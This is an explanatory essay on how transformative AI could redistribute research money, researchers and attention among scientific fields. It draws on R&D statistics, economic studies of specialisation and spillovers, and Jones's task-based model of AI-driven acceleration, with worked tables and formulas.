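# How transformative AI could change the division of research effort among scientific fields

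## How research effort is divided among fields, and what AI could change

Research effort is the money, computing power, and researchers' time and attention that go into a scientific field or topic. Its allocation is how a given total is divided among fields, or among topics within a field. This division results from many separate decisions by governments, companies, universities, journals and individual scientists, and more recently by the firms that own large artificial intelligence (AI) models. AI may change the allocation because it helps some kinds of research far more than others. For example, AI can do much of the work on a mathematical proof, but biologists testing whether a drug is safe still have to wait to see how it affects patients.

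### Who divides what

Most research money comes from companies. *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023*, from the US National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, estimates that American spending on research and development (R&D) was $993 billion in 2024. Businesses paid for about three quarters of it and the federal government for a little under a fifth. Two thirds of the total went to experimental development, which turns existing knowledge into products, and about 15% went to basic research, which has no particular use in view. China's spending is weighted even more toward companies and away from basic research. The yearly bulletin of its National Bureau of Statistics (国家统计局), *2025年全国科技经费投入统计公报* (2026), shows that companies accounted for 77.4% of R&D spending in 2025, counted by who does the work rather than who pays, and that basic research received 7.2%.

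Companies and governments choose which fields to fund on different grounds. The Association of American Universities points out that market incentives steer private money towards applied research and development, where the path to a return is clearer. Governments pay for much of the rest, and how much each field gets depends largely on how they divide the money among agencies. In the United States, the Department of Health and Human Services supplies 55% of the federal money that universities spend on R&D, and 87% of that money goes to the life sciences. The Department of Defense puts more than half of its university money into engineering. A legislature that raises one agency's budget and cuts another's therefore also moves money between disciplines, even if it never debates that shift.

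Researchers change fields more slowly than funding does. Universities divide researchers among fields when they create professorships and admit doctoral students, and companies do so when they hire. Scientists also divide their own time by choosing which problems to work on, within the limits set by their grants and employers. Training keeps most of them close to the field they started in. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) explains why: as the stock of knowledge grows, one person can master a smaller share of it, so individual expertise narrows.

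Research gets attention when other scientists read it, cite it and build on it. Journal editors and referees ration that attention by deciding what to publish, and scientists ration it further by choosing what to read. Paper counts give a rough idea of which fields get attention. According to FASEB's *Washington Update*, a newsletter from a federation of American biology societies, the health sciences produced 36% of US science and engineering publications in 2024. That is close to their share of university research spending, about a third. But paper counts measure output, and they give every paper equal weight regardless of how many people read it or how much it changes its field.

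The newest gatekeepers of research are the organizations that control computing power. Universities and national laboratories allocate time on their supercomputers. But a few companies hold the largest stocks of AI chips, and they decide which models outsiders may use, at what price, and how much capacity to keep for their own research. They also choose which scientific problems to build special tools for. Google DeepMind chose protein structure prediction and released a tool for it, AlphaFold 2, in 2021. George Richardson (2026), in *AI and science are colliding. How will they fuse?*, suggests that free access probably helped laboratories work the tool into their existing methods. A company's choice of problem and price can therefore draw researchers to that problem in thousands of laboratories, even though it neither employs nor funds them.

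These resources are partly interchangeable. In Jones's model, a laboratory splits a fixed budget between people and machines to get the most progress per dollar. When AI improves, the laboratory can shift spending towards it. A laboratory can rent more computing power within a day if capacity is available, but training an immunologist takes most of a decade.

### The division by field in 2024

Official statistics show the split by field most clearly for universities. The table below gives American universities' R&D spending by field in fiscal 2024 (July 2023 to June 2024 for most of them), from NCSES's *Universities Report 8.1% Growth in R&D Expenditures in FY 2024* (2026). The last column shows how much of each field's money came from the federal government.

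| Field | Spending ($ billion) | Share of total | Federal share of the field's money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life sciences | 66.8 | 57% | 55% |
| Engineering | 19.3 | 16% | 63% |
| Physical sciences | 7.5 | 6% | 66% |
| Geosciences, atmospheric and ocean sciences | 4.4 | 4% | 66% |
| Computer and information sciences | 4.0 | 3% | 66% |
| Social sciences | 3.9 | 3% | 33% |
| Psychology | 1.7 | 1% | 59% |
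| Mathematics and statistics | 1.2 | 1% | 62% |
| All other fields | 8.8 | 8% | 27% |
| Total | 117.6 | 100% | 55% |

Research spending in the life sciences is about 57 times that in mathematics. Some of that gap reflects the cost of laboratory animals, clinics and microscopes, which mathematicians don't need, rather than a difference in priority. Spending is a poor measure of how many people work in a field, and an even poorer measure of how much they discover.

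The proportions depend on whose money one counts. Federal agencies also pay for research in their own laboratories and in companies, and NCSES's *Federal obligations for research, by detailed field of R&D* covers all of it. In the preliminary figures for fiscal 2025, the life sciences account for 39% of $95.2 billion, the physical sciences 13% and computer science 5%. Neither breakdown includes what companies spend of their own money, which matters a good deal for computer science. Businesses paid for only about 5% of university research in that field, so the large sums that technology companies spend on AI hardly appear in the table.

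The split among disciplines also changes slowly. Between 2010 and 2024, American university R&D spending nearly doubled in current dollars, while computer science's share of it rose from 2.7% to 3.4%, according to NCSES's *Higher education R&D expenditures at institutions in the standard form survey population*. The share grew this little even though modern machine learning, which came out of computer science, rose during the same period. This record is evidence against expecting AI to rearrange public science within a few years.

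### Three separate questions

Discussions of AI's effect on science often run together three things that can happen independently of one another.

One is whether effort moves between disciplines, for example from chemistry to computer science. Budgets and staff numbers can answer that.

Another question is whether effort moves between topics inside a discipline. Suppose that half of all structural biologists drop the proteins they were studying and take up ones for which an AI tool gives good predictions. This would change biology a great deal without changing the table above, which puts all the life sciences on a single line. Even the finer official breakdown behind it has just one figure, $20.8 billion, for the biological and biomedical sciences. One has to look at the papers to see such a shift. Most of the evidence about AI so far concerns shifts between topics, and it is easy to misread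 as evidence about shifts between disciplines. Richardson reports a common worry that scientists will crowd onto "AI-shaped" problems and neglect others. That would be narrowing, the concentration of research effort on fewer or more similar topics, and it could happen inside every discipline at once while each kept its budget.

The remaining question is whether rates of progress in different fields will become correlated, rising and falling together. Knowing that effort is spread evenly among fields is not enough to answer it, as a small invented example shows.

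Suppose a country has 100 scientists, split evenly between soil science and astronomy. Over four years, soil science makes 4, 1, 4 and 1 important advances, and astronomy makes 4, 4, 1 and 1. Both fields average 2.5 advances a year, but the correlation between their yearly counts is zero, so a good year in one field doesn't help predict a good year in the other.

Suppose 40 of the soil scientists now move to astronomy, and both fields come to rely on the same AI model to analyse their data. The model improves sharply in the first and third years. Over four years, astronomy, with 90 people, makes 8, 2, 8 and 2 advances, while soil science, with 10, makes 2, 1, 2 and 1. Effort is now concentrated in astronomy, and the two fields' yearly numbers of advances are perfectly correlated.

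In the example, the correlation comes from a shared tool. It can also come from spillovers, where an advance in one field makes research in another more productive, usually after a delay. The difference matters to a funder who spreads grants evenly in case one field stalls. If every grantee depends on the same model, the funder gets less protection than the budget suggests, because a flaw in that model affects them all at once.

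### Transformative AI, and AI in late 2026

How much AI changes the division of research effort depends on how capable it becomes. The extreme case is usually called transformative AI, a term that in this sense comes from Holden Karnofsky, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) defined it as AI that brings about a transition "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". Because this leaves so much to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed definition, under which AI must meet at least one of three conditions. It could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that drives such a transition. It could do the work behind most of the world's full-time jobs, or over half of all wages, at roughly the cost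 of employing people. Or it could itself be the technology that drives the transition, as with surveillance or autonomous weapons.

The definition of transformative AI sets a higher bar than readers tend to assume. Muehlhauser wrote in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* that most people who encounter the definition misunderstand it, confusing it with looser talk of a "fourth industrial revolution". Jones quantifies it for a model as a tenfold rise in the rate of progress.

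Karnofsky defines transformative AI by the size of its effect on the world, so it does not have to be good at everything. He expressly allows for systems that speed up a few very important areas of science and remain limited elsewhere. Transformative AI could therefore speed up some fields much more than others, and perhaps is even likely to do so for a time.

In *Science in the Age of Algorithms*, the economists Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025) argue that AI will reorganise research even if transformative AI never arrives. One of their programs looks for counterexamples to formal theories, a task that used to depend on individual flair. It trains a predictive model on a set of data, then searches for the smallest cases in which the model's predictions differ sharply from the theory's. They applied it to the standard theory of how people choose between risky options. The program rediscovered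 the Allais paradox, a famous counterexample from 1953, and found new ones. In experiments with real incentives, people violated the theory in the new cases about as often as they do in the classic ones.

By December 2026, AI systems do much more than this. As agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, they often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of the research there. In laboratory science, they predict structures and suggest candidates that someone must then make and test.

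### How AI could move effort

Five forces could turn these abilities into a different allocation.

- AI raises productivity by unequal amounts, so a dollar or a year of work buys much more extra progress in some fields than in others.
- Topics with abundant data suit AI tools, which learn from past examples, and researchers may drift towards those topics and away from thinly documented ones.
- Where people or machines can check a result cheaply, as with a computer program or a formal proof, researchers can use AI's output at once instead of queuing for an experiment.
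- AI lowers the cost of changing field, because it can supply knowledge that a newcomer would otherwise need years to acquire.
- AI research itself attracts money, talented people and chips that other sciences might have used.

Abundant data and easy checking tend to concentrate research on problems that suit machines, but easier entry into new fields works against this. Jones suggests that AI's ability to combine knowledge from many areas may help researchers overcome the limits of narrow expertise. Even tools that need a lot of data can spread effort in some circumstances. Richardson's group found that researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 were more likely to submit protein structures unlike those already known, apparently because a good prediction made an unfamiliar protein less risky to study.

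The effect of unequal productivity is the hardest of the five to predict, because it can draw effort into a field or release it for use elsewhere. If AI halves the cost of determining a protein's structure, a funder who values having many more structures may double the budget, while one who needs only a fixed set can get it for half the money and spend the rest on fieldwork. The outcome depends on how much more of a field's results people want once those results become cheap, and on whether another task that AI has not sped up, such as a clinical trial, has become the bottleneck that limits overall progress. If it has, the next dollar may do the most good there.

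## Before AI: specialised researchers and slow exchange between fields

Before AI, two kinds of friction kept research effort from moving between fields. Researchers spent years learning one field and seldom left it, and a discovery in one field could take a long time to reach people in another. Either friction can occur without the other. For example, scientists who never change subject may still read widely outside it. Economists have measured both frictions, mostly from papers and patents, and found that ideas moved between fields much more easily than researchers did.

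### The burden of knowledge

Each generation of inventors must learn more than the last before reaching the frontier of a subject, a problem Jones (2008) named the "burden of knowledge" in *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'*. Inventors can cope by studying for longer, which leaves fewer years for inventing, or by narrowing their expertise and relying on colleagues for the rest. Jones's example is the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither really knew how to turn it into a working chip. Federico Faggin did, and he may have been the only person in the world who did.

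Jones tested the idea on 2.1 million American patents granted between 1975 and 1999. Patent records don't give dates of birth, so Jones used a program to look inventors up on a website of birthdays drawn from public records, and found about 56,000 of them. Over the period, the average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33. The age at which inventors got their first patent rose by 0.66 years per decade. Jones measured specialisation by how often inventors working alone switched between 414 technology classes from one patent to the next, leaving out teams because a team can enter a new field by adding a member who already knows it. Switching fell by about 6% a decade.

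Jones estimated how much knowledge lay behind a patent by counting the patents it cites, the patents those cite, and so on. Fields with more knowledge behind their patents had bigger teams, and inventors working alone in them switched fields less often. Drug patents averaged 2.91 inventors, compared with 1.41 for amusement devices. Surprisingly, inventors got their first patent at about age 29 in 31 of the 36 categories Jones compared, regardless of how much there was to learn.

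Jones explains this by how people choose careers. Suppose inventing drugs took five more years of study than inventing toys and paid no better. Fewer people would become drug inventors, and those who did would face less competition and earn more, until the two careers were worth the same over a lifetime. In Jones's model, people whose careers are worth the same are willing to study for the same length of time, so drug inventors cope with the extra knowledge by covering a narrower part of their field. The model also implies that if an AI tool cut the learning that one field demands, newcomers would arrive until the added competition cancelled the advantage.

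*against the burden of knowledge*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that researchers don't have to learn everything that came before them. A new framework can replace an old one, as chemistry replaced alchemy and symbolic equations replaced the geometric algebra of the Greeks. That is true, but Jones's argument still holds if new material accumulated faster than such replacements reduced what researchers had to learn. The later starts and narrower range of American inventors suggest that it did. Bigger teams alone would be weaker evidence, since cheaper travel and email could also have produced them.

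### What it costs to change direction

Researchers who change direction anyway tend to do less well. Ryan Hill, Yian Yin, Carolyn Stein and colleagues, including Jones, measured this difference in *The pivot penalty in research* (2025), using about 26 million papers published since 1970 and 1.7 million patents. They compared the journals each paper cites with those its authors had cited over the previous three years, scoring it from 0 (the same mix) to 1 (no overlap). Of the papers published in 2020, 7.4% of those closest to their authors' earlier work were among the 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with 2.2% of those furthest from it. The gap has widened over five decades.

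Hill and colleagues tested whether the penalty arises because weaker researchers move more often, for example because their old topic no longer yields results. They looked at researchers whom events had pushed out of a topic or pulled into a new one. Some had relied on studies that journals later retracted, and others turned to COVID-19 in 2020. The penalty appeared in both groups. Citations also depend on how well readers know an author. Part of the penalty may therefore reflect a newcomer's missing reputation rather than worse research, though the distinction hardly matters to someone deciding whether to move.

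In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the economist Kyle Myers estimated how much funders must pay researchers to change direction. He used data from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, which sometimes sets aside $2 million to $3 million for work on a named topic, such as brain tumours in children. Myers measured how similar each call for applications was to each scientist's earlier papers, then looked at who applied. Scientists leave their usual line of work only if they expect enough money in return, so he could infer from their applications how they weigh money against staying with that work.

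Scientists wanted large sums of money to change the direction of their research. Myers (2019), in *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, estimated that they would want to expect roughly $4 million before changing direction by 30%. This is far more than any common NIH grant pays, although changes of that size are common in the data. An abstract of the work, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), expresses the same finding as a shift of one standard deviation, which takes four times the funds, or an extra $1 million a year. According to *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), a summary from the American Economic Association, money affects whether a scientist applies for funding, but the similarity of the scientist's work to the call matters much more. The effect of similarity is about 100 times larger for scientists in the top percentile of similarity than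 for those at the 80th percentile.

A move of one standard deviation is a small change of topic. In an online appendix, Myers gives the example of a virologist who has just tested Zika vaccines in monkeys. A dengue vaccine trial in monkeys would be a very similar next project, and a DNA vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV would be roughly one standard deviation less similar. Outsiders would probably say that both projects belong to the same specialty. Myers's price therefore applies to moves between topics within biomedicine. He does not estimate the price of moving a virologist into computer science, which is presumably much higher.

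Myers compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. The winners published more, and on subjects closer to what the NIH had asked for, but both effects faded after four to five years. Still, more productive scientists tend to pursue such calls, which he says may more than make up for the extra cost. He was surprised that no major funder had a grant just for changing a laboratory's focus. Funders pay for results, and a scientist who is retraining has none for a year or two.

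### An answer split between two literatures

Researchers who stay in their own field sometimes miss relevant findings from others. The best-known example comes from *Fish oil, Raynaud's syndrome, and undiscovered public knowledge* (1986), by Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago. In Raynaud's syndrome, the small blood vessels of the fingers and toes close up in the cold. Doctors who studied it had reported that patients' blood tended to be unusually thick, their platelets clumped easily and their vessels constricted readily. Meanwhile, nutrition researchers had reported that fish oil makes blood flow more easily, keeps platelets from clumping and relaxes blood vessels.

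Together, these reports suggest that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's. Swanson found no published paper that made the connection. The two groups of researchers rarely cited each other, and others rarely cited them together. Swanson was not a physician and had done no experiments. In 1989 Ralph DiGiacomo and colleagues published a small controlled trial in which fish oil helped patients tolerate cold for longer, but only if their Raynaud's wasn't caused by another illness.

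Two years after the first case, Swanson found a second, which linked magnesium to migraine. We can't infer from two successes how many such pairs exist, and many plausible chains of this kind must fail when tested in a trial. But the example shows that ideas can fail to pass between fields even when no researcher needs to change careers. Someone only had to read both sets of papers to make this discovery, and no one's job or training gave them a reason to.

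### Which fields feed which

Most fields are less isolated from each other than these two literatures were. *Innovation Networks and R&D Allocation* (Liu and Ma, 2024) maps knowledge flows among 131 technology classes, using more than 36 million patents from over 40 patent offices. The strength of each link is a share of citations. If 30 of every 100 citations in medical patents are to computing patents, the link from computing to medicine has a strength of 0.3. Computing is then "upstream" of medicine, because knowledge flows from the cited field to the citing one.

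Patents in every field cite a few central fields heavily, but patents in those fields seldom cite the rest. Medical science is the most central field, computing is second, and measuring and testing is fifth. The citation links between fields change slowly. Links in one year correlate almost perfectly with those ten years later, and the correlation is still above 0.8 after thirty years. In the United States, the links have a correlation of only 0.32 with trade among industries, so they don't simply reflect which industries buy from which.

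A citation in a patent may be little more than a legal formality, so Liu and Ma tested whether knowledge flows along the citation links between fields. For each field and year, they added up the patents filed in every other field over the previous ten years, giving more weight to fields with stronger links. This total predicted the field's new patents, even after they controlled for its own R&D spending. When they reversed the direction and used past patents from downstream fields, they found no effect.

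This asymmetry is good evidence of spillovers. If linked fields were only responding to the same boom, downstream patents should predict upstream patents just as well as the reverse. Liu and Ma also guarded against shared booms by using changes in tax rules that made research cheaper in some fields than in others for reasons unrelated to scientific opportunity, and the link between fields remained. Progress in neighbouring fields was therefore already somewhat correlated before AI, with downstream fields following upstream ones over several years.

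### The best division, worked through for three fields

Spillovers give a government a reason to divide research money differently from a market. A company that makes a discovery in semiconductors earns nothing from most of what other industries later build on it. In Liu and Ma's simplified model of a market, companies therefore divide their research among fields in proportion to current consumer demand. A planner who cares about long-run growth would put more into the central fields, because a discovery there makes later research more productive in many other fields, which pass the benefit on to others.

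Liu and Ma's rule for the best allocation is

γ′ = [ρ / (ρ + λ)] · β′ · [I − Ω / (1 + ρ/λ)]⁻¹

Here γ lists the share of research effort each field should get, and β lists the weights consumers put on the fields' products. Ω is the table of citation shares, and I is the identity matrix, the table that would apply if every field drew only on itself. The discount rate, ρ, measures how impatient the planner is, and λ measures how quickly new research adds to a field's knowledge. These two rates matter through their ratio, ρ/λ. The lower it is, the more weight the planner gives to spillovers that arrive years later.

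The rule is easier to follow when rearranged. Let d = λ/(λ + ρ), which is close to 1 for a patient planner. Then

share of field j = (1 − d) × consumers' weight on field j + d × (each field's share × the proportion of its citations that go to field j, added up over all fields)

A field's share of research effort depends partly on how useful it is to consumers and partly on how useful it is to other fields, and its usefulness to another field matters more if that field is itself important.

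In an invented economy with three fields, consumers give computing a weight of 20%, medicine 60% and food processing 20%. Patents in each field cite other patents as follows.

| Patents in | Citations to computing | Citations to medicine | Citations to food processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| Medicine | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| Food processing | 30% | 30% | 40% |

Applying the rule at different levels of patience gives these shares of research effort:

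| Field | Completely impatient | Fairly impatient (ρ/λ = 1/2) | Patient (ρ/λ = 1/8) | Growth only (ρ/λ near 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | 20% | 40% | 52% | 60% |
| Medicine | 60% | 45% | 36% | 30% |
| Food processing | 20% | 15% | 12% | 10% |

For the patient planner, d is 8/9. Computing gets one ninth of its consumer weight of 20%, which is about 2 percentage points. It also gets eight ninths of the fields' use of computing, weighted by their shares of research effort. That weighted use is 0.8 × 52 + 0.3 × 36 + 0.3 × 12 = 56, which adds about 50 points and brings computing's share to 52%. Nearly all of this share comes from computing's usefulness to research, including research in computing itself. The differences are larger in the real network, where the most central class should get about twice as much as the fifth, ten times as much as the twentieth and thirty times as much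 as the fiftieth to maximise growth.

The formula has no term for how productive each field's researchers are. If AI made computing researchers ten times as productive and changed nothing else, knowledge in computing would grow faster, but the best shares of researchers across fields would stay the same. Adding 1% more researchers to computing would still bring the same proportional gain, so a planner would have no new reason to move anyone. This result depends on Liu and Ma's simplest assumptions. In their more general version, links and consumer weights can change as knowledge grows, and the best shares can change with them. Even under the simple rule, an AI tool that led food scientists to draw more heavily on computing would move effort towards computing. A later growth model extends such networks to automated research.

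### How far the United States is from the best division

Liu and Ma compared this ideal with how companies in each country divided their research in 2010. For the United States, they estimate that moving to the best allocation would be worth as much to people as 8.04% more consumption every year. The gain would be 5.64% for Japan, 5.60% for China and 4.09% for Germany. Germany would gain less than Japan, even though it divides its research less efficiently, because German inventors build more on foreign discoveries and so depend less on how Germany divides its own research. About 70% of the citations in American patents are to other American patents, so dividing research poorly does more harm in the United States.

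The estimate for the United States used to be much larger. In their first version, Liu and Ma (2021) put the gain at more than 19.6% just for becoming as efficient as Japan. By the version of Liu and Ma (2023), the estimate had fallen to 8.04% for adopting the best division of research effort. The estimated gain fell by more than half even though the reform was bigger, so the exact number deserves little trust. The direction seems more reliable, since Liu and Ma got similar results when they measured the links between fields in several other ways.

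Liu and Ma's data on research spending come from the accounts of more than 110,000 companies and therefore exclude government spending. American public money goes disproportionately to basic research and the life sciences, so it may already correct some of the imbalance they found in company spending.

### A shared tool: X-ray crystallography

Tools can also cross between fields, and X-ray crystallography is a good precedent for AI because so many sciences adopted it. In 1912 Max von Laue and two colleagues showed that a crystal scatters X-rays into a regular pattern of spots. The next year, William Lawrence Bragg used such patterns to work out the arrangement of atoms in table salt. In principle, anyone who could grow a good crystal could then find out where its atoms were.

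Mineralogists and metallurgists took up the method within about a decade. Chemists then applied it to larger molecules, and Dorothy Hodgkin solved the structures of penicillin in 1945 and vitamin B12 in the 1950s. Biologists waited longest, until John Kendrew and colleagues published the first rough structure of a protein, myoglobin, in 1958, 45 years after Bragg's work on salt.

The physics was the same in every case, but each field had its own bottleneck. The spots show how strongly X-rays scatter in each direction but not how the waves line up with one another, and a crystallographer needs both to work out where the atoms are. Herbert Hauptman and Jerome Karle found a way to calculate the missing information for small molecules, but their method did not work for molecules as big as proteins. Max Perutz recovered it for proteins by attaching heavy atoms to them and comparing the patterns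 with and without those atoms. Many proteins would not form crystals at all, and better mathematics or X-ray equipment could not fix that.

Crystallographers formed their own community, with an international union and a journal, *Acta Crystallographica*, first published in 1948. But the sciences that used crystallography did not merge. Mineralogists still studied rocks and biologists still studied living cells, in separate departments and with separate grants. Progress in these fields did not rise and fall together either, because the breakthroughs came decades apart. A general-purpose AI model is available to every field on the day of its release, which removes one source of delay, but researchers still have to grow the crystals they study.

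### How far "siloed" is fair

The word "siloed" describes researchers better than it describes fields. In *The Death of Renaissance Scientist*, Risha, Lin and colleagues sorted 2.8 million scientists into specialists, who had at least half of their papers in one of 292 fields, and generalists. The share of generalists fell from about 49% in the 1960s to 36% in the 2010s. Among scientists with longer records, 77% stayed in the same category throughout their careers. This suggests that most of the decline came from new scientists who were specialised from the start, much as Jones's theory would predict, rather than from older ones narrowing their focus.

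Even so, the average scientist in their data published in four fields, and more than a third were still generalists. In *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* (2019), An Zeng and colleagues found that researchers now change topic more often than earlier generations did. This can be compatible with growing specialisation if researchers move more between neighbouring topics while staying inside one field.

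Teams make up for some of this specialisation, but a chemist and a statistician working together don't seem to fully replace one person who knows both subjects. Risha and colleagues found that interdisciplinary teams made up entirely of generalists were 31% more likely than teams made up entirely of specialists to write highly disruptive papers, meaning papers that later authors cite without also citing the earlier work behind them.

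Fields as a whole were mostly not "siloed". Liu and Ma's map shows a steady flow from computing, medicine and measurement into almost every other field, and crystallography spread from physics to biology without departments having to merge. The term best fits pairs of specialties far from these central fields, such as the ones Swanson found, where each had something the other needed but neither had reason to look. Better search and reading tools could make the most difference there, because connecting their work took little effort and didn't require anyone to give up a specialty.

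## Why the same AI speeds up some fields more than others

Finding out what others have published is only one part of research, and the other parts differ greatly between fields. A mathematician mostly thinks and writes, while a cancer researcher also has to grow cells, dose mice and recruit patients. Jones built these differences into a model of how AI changes the rate of progress, to try to measure what Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has called the "marginal returns to intelligence".

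### Research as a set of tasks

Jones treats a field as a set of tasks, such as choosing a question, collecting data, analysing them and writing up the result. People can do every task, and machines, which include microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI, can do some of them. A laboratory with a fixed budget gives a task to a machine if that produces more output per dollar than paying a person.

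How much a better AI speeds up a field depends on the share of its tasks that machines do, how well they do them, and a number, θ (theta), that measures how much slow tasks hold back the rest.

θ determines which kind of average turns output at the separate tasks into overall progress. Suppose research consists of two equally important tasks, and a machine becomes a million times better at one of them. With an ordinary average (θ = 1), overall progress rises about 500,000 times. With a geometric mean (θ = 0) it rises 1,000 times, and with a harmonic mean (θ = −1) it doesn't quite double. Jones assumes that θ is below zero, so tasks that stay slow become bottlenecks.

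When θ is −1, research behaves like a project whose steps are done one after another. The total time is the sum of the steps' times, so making one step instant saves only the time that step used to take. Amdahl's law describes the same limit on speeding up a computer system by speeding up one of its parts.

### How much faster research could go

Jones's formula gives the factor G by which the rate of progress rises when machines improve and also take over tasks from people. With some of his symbols changed, it is

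G = [ m · q^(−b) · (1 − h(1 − γ))/γ + h(1 − m) ]^(−1/b), where b = θ/(θ − 1)

Here m is the share of spending that goes to machines at the start, γ is the share of tasks they do at the start, q is how many times better they become, and h is the fraction of today's human tasks that people go on doing. If machines become unlimitedly good, the first term disappears and

G = [ h(1 − m) ]^(−1/b)

Wages make up about two thirds of R&D spending in rich countries, so Jones sets m at one third. With θ = −1, the exponent −1/b is −2, and the formula gives these upper limits:

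| Human tasks that AI takes over | h(1 − m) | Greatest possible rise in the rate of progress |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2/3 | 2.25 times |
| 25% | 1/2 | 4 times |
| 50% | 1/3 | 9 times |
| 90% | 1/15 | 225 times |

The first row is the most surprising, because unlimited intelligence at everything machines do today would only slightly more than double the rate of progress. For example, suppose a laboratory spends $3 million a year, including $1 million on machines, and each project takes three years, including one year of machine work. If the machines become instant and free, two years of human work remain. The laboratory can use the $1 million it saves to hire 50% more people, which cuts those two years to 16 months. Each project then takes 16 months instead of 36, so progress is 2.25 times as fast.

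If AI also takes over a quarter of the human tasks, 18 months of human work remain, and paying the original staff for that time takes only half the budget. The laboratory can then double its staff and finish in nine months, four times as fast as before. Each task that AI takes over therefore saves time and frees money for the tasks that people still do.

These limits are generous because they assume that every machine in the laboratory becomes unlimitedly good. If AI does only half of the machine tasks and unimproved telescopes or centrifuges do the rest, the 2.25 falls to 1.44. Taking over more tasks isn't enough by itself either. If machines that now do half of all tasks took over the rest without getting any better, progress would again rise only by a factor of 2.25.

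Jones sets the threshold for transformative AI at a tenfold rise because the industrial revolution raised economic growth to about 10 to 20 times its rate before 1700. With θ = −1, AI has to take over roughly half of all human research tasks before a tenfold rise becomes possible, however capable it is. If it takes over 60%, machines must also become about 100 times as productive, while at 80%, about 10 times is enough. The required share of tasks depends heavily on θ, and would fall from roughly half to only about 30% if θ were −1/2.

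Smaller accelerations would still matter a great deal. Jones calculates that if AI raised yearly productivity growth from 1.8% to 2.6%, people in 150 years would be about 50 times as well off as people today.

All these figures describe the initial jump in the rate of progress. In many fields, each further advance takes more effort than the last (diminishing returns to research), so the jump fades as the easier discoveries run out. Two fields that get the same initial boost from AI could therefore progress at different rates later.

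### Pure mathematics and drug development

Jones expects AI to help most in fields such as pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all tasks are mental, and much less in drug development and particle physics, where experiments make up a large share of the work. If AI with unlimited capabilities did 90% of the tasks humans now do in mathematics and 25% of those in drug development, progress would rise 225-fold in mathematics and fourfold in drug development. These percentages are only illustrations, since Jones doesn't estimate the shares for either field.

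Mathematicians can also check AI's work more easily than biologists can, as the Google economist Mihai Codreanu points out in Peter Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (2026). A biologist with a thousand AI predictions about proteins may still need to run a thousand experiments to test them. Even AlphaFold, which made one important task in biology far quicker, has not by itself sped up drug design much, according to Jones.

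The size of the gap depends on how strong bottlenecks are. Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor had earlier estimated θ for each of hundreds of scientific and technological fields. They found it below zero in all of them and about −1 in the median field. This is the best evidence for strong bottlenecks, but it comes from differences among people who do research together, and machines may not combine with people the way people combine with one another.

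Jones also argues from experience. Inverting the matrix for one large regression would take him a lifetime by hand, and his computer does it in a minute, yet economists' progress in understanding the economy hasn't sped up nearly as much. But if such arithmetic were only 5% of an economist's work, a millionfold improvement would only double progress, even with θ = 0. The slow advance of economics might therefore mean that bottlenecks are strong, or just that computers took over a small part of the job.

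### Data-rich biology and anomaly-sparse physics

Fields also differ in how much material AI can learn from. *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) contrasts biology, which has abundant data, with physics, which is short of anomalies (observations that existing theories can't explain). A model trained on many known cases is good at predicting cases that fall between them, but it is less useful to a physicist who needs a new theory to explain a handful of odd results.

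They divide research into four stages: generating questions, generating ideas, generating designs and testing. So far AI has helped most with design, for example by proposing molecules, and less with deciding what to ask. They expect people to remain indispensable where data are sparse, because work there takes judgement, such as guessing at causes, seeing analogies and weighing conflicting aims. They also expect fields to gain more if a larger share of their scientists are experts in using AI.

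Biology's data make AI useful at the design stage, but its experiments limit what a better design can achieve. Agrawal and colleagues are more optimistic than Jones about the combined effect. In their formula, research productivity is the product of a term for each stage, so a tenfold improvement in one stage raises overall productivity tenfold if the others stay the same.

Drug development could gain more from AI than Jones's task shares imply, but only to the extent that AI can identify which candidates are worth testing. Suppose a laboratory can test 100 compounds a year and one of them usually works. If AI picks better candidates and three of them work, the laboratory makes three times as many discoveries with the same number of tests. But if AI only produces more candidates of the same quality, the laboratory still tests 100 and finds one.

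The assumption that people will keep the advantage in judgement for about ten years is more doubtful. Agrawal and colleagues published it in March 2026, and by September Hall had reported that AI had solved open problems in mathematics. Mathematicians working on an unsolved problem have few closely similar examples to learn from, so this result suggests that easy checking can partly make up for sparse data. Physicists can't easily check a theory if they need a new particle accelerator to test it.

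### Should effort follow the faster field?

If AI makes one field ten times as productive as another, whether a funder should give it more money or less depends on how far progress in one field can substitute for progress in the other. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, s. It is high for two ways of generating cheap electricity, because either one is enough. It is low for batteries and the motors they power, because an electric car needs both.

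Let e₁ and e₂ be the research effort in two fields and a₁ and a₂ their productivity, so that a₁e₁ and a₂e₂ are the amounts of progress they make. The standard way to combine them into a total value V is

V = [ (a₁e₁)^((s−1)/s) + (a₂e₂)^((s−1)/s) ]^(s/(s−1))

An extra unit of effort in the first field adds V^(1/s) · a₁^((s−1)/s) · e₁^(−1/s) to the total, and the expression for the second field is the same with a₂ and e₂. At the best division the two gains must be equal, since otherwise moving some effort across would raise the total. Setting them equal, cancelling V^(1/s) and raising both sides to the power s gives

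e₁/e₂ = (a₁/a₂)^(s−1)

If the first field is ten times as productive as the second, the best division is as follows.

| Elasticity of substitution, s | Effort in the faster field for each unit in the slower one | Faster field's share of all effort | Progress in the faster field for each unit in the slower one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 91% | 100 |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 24% | 3.2 |

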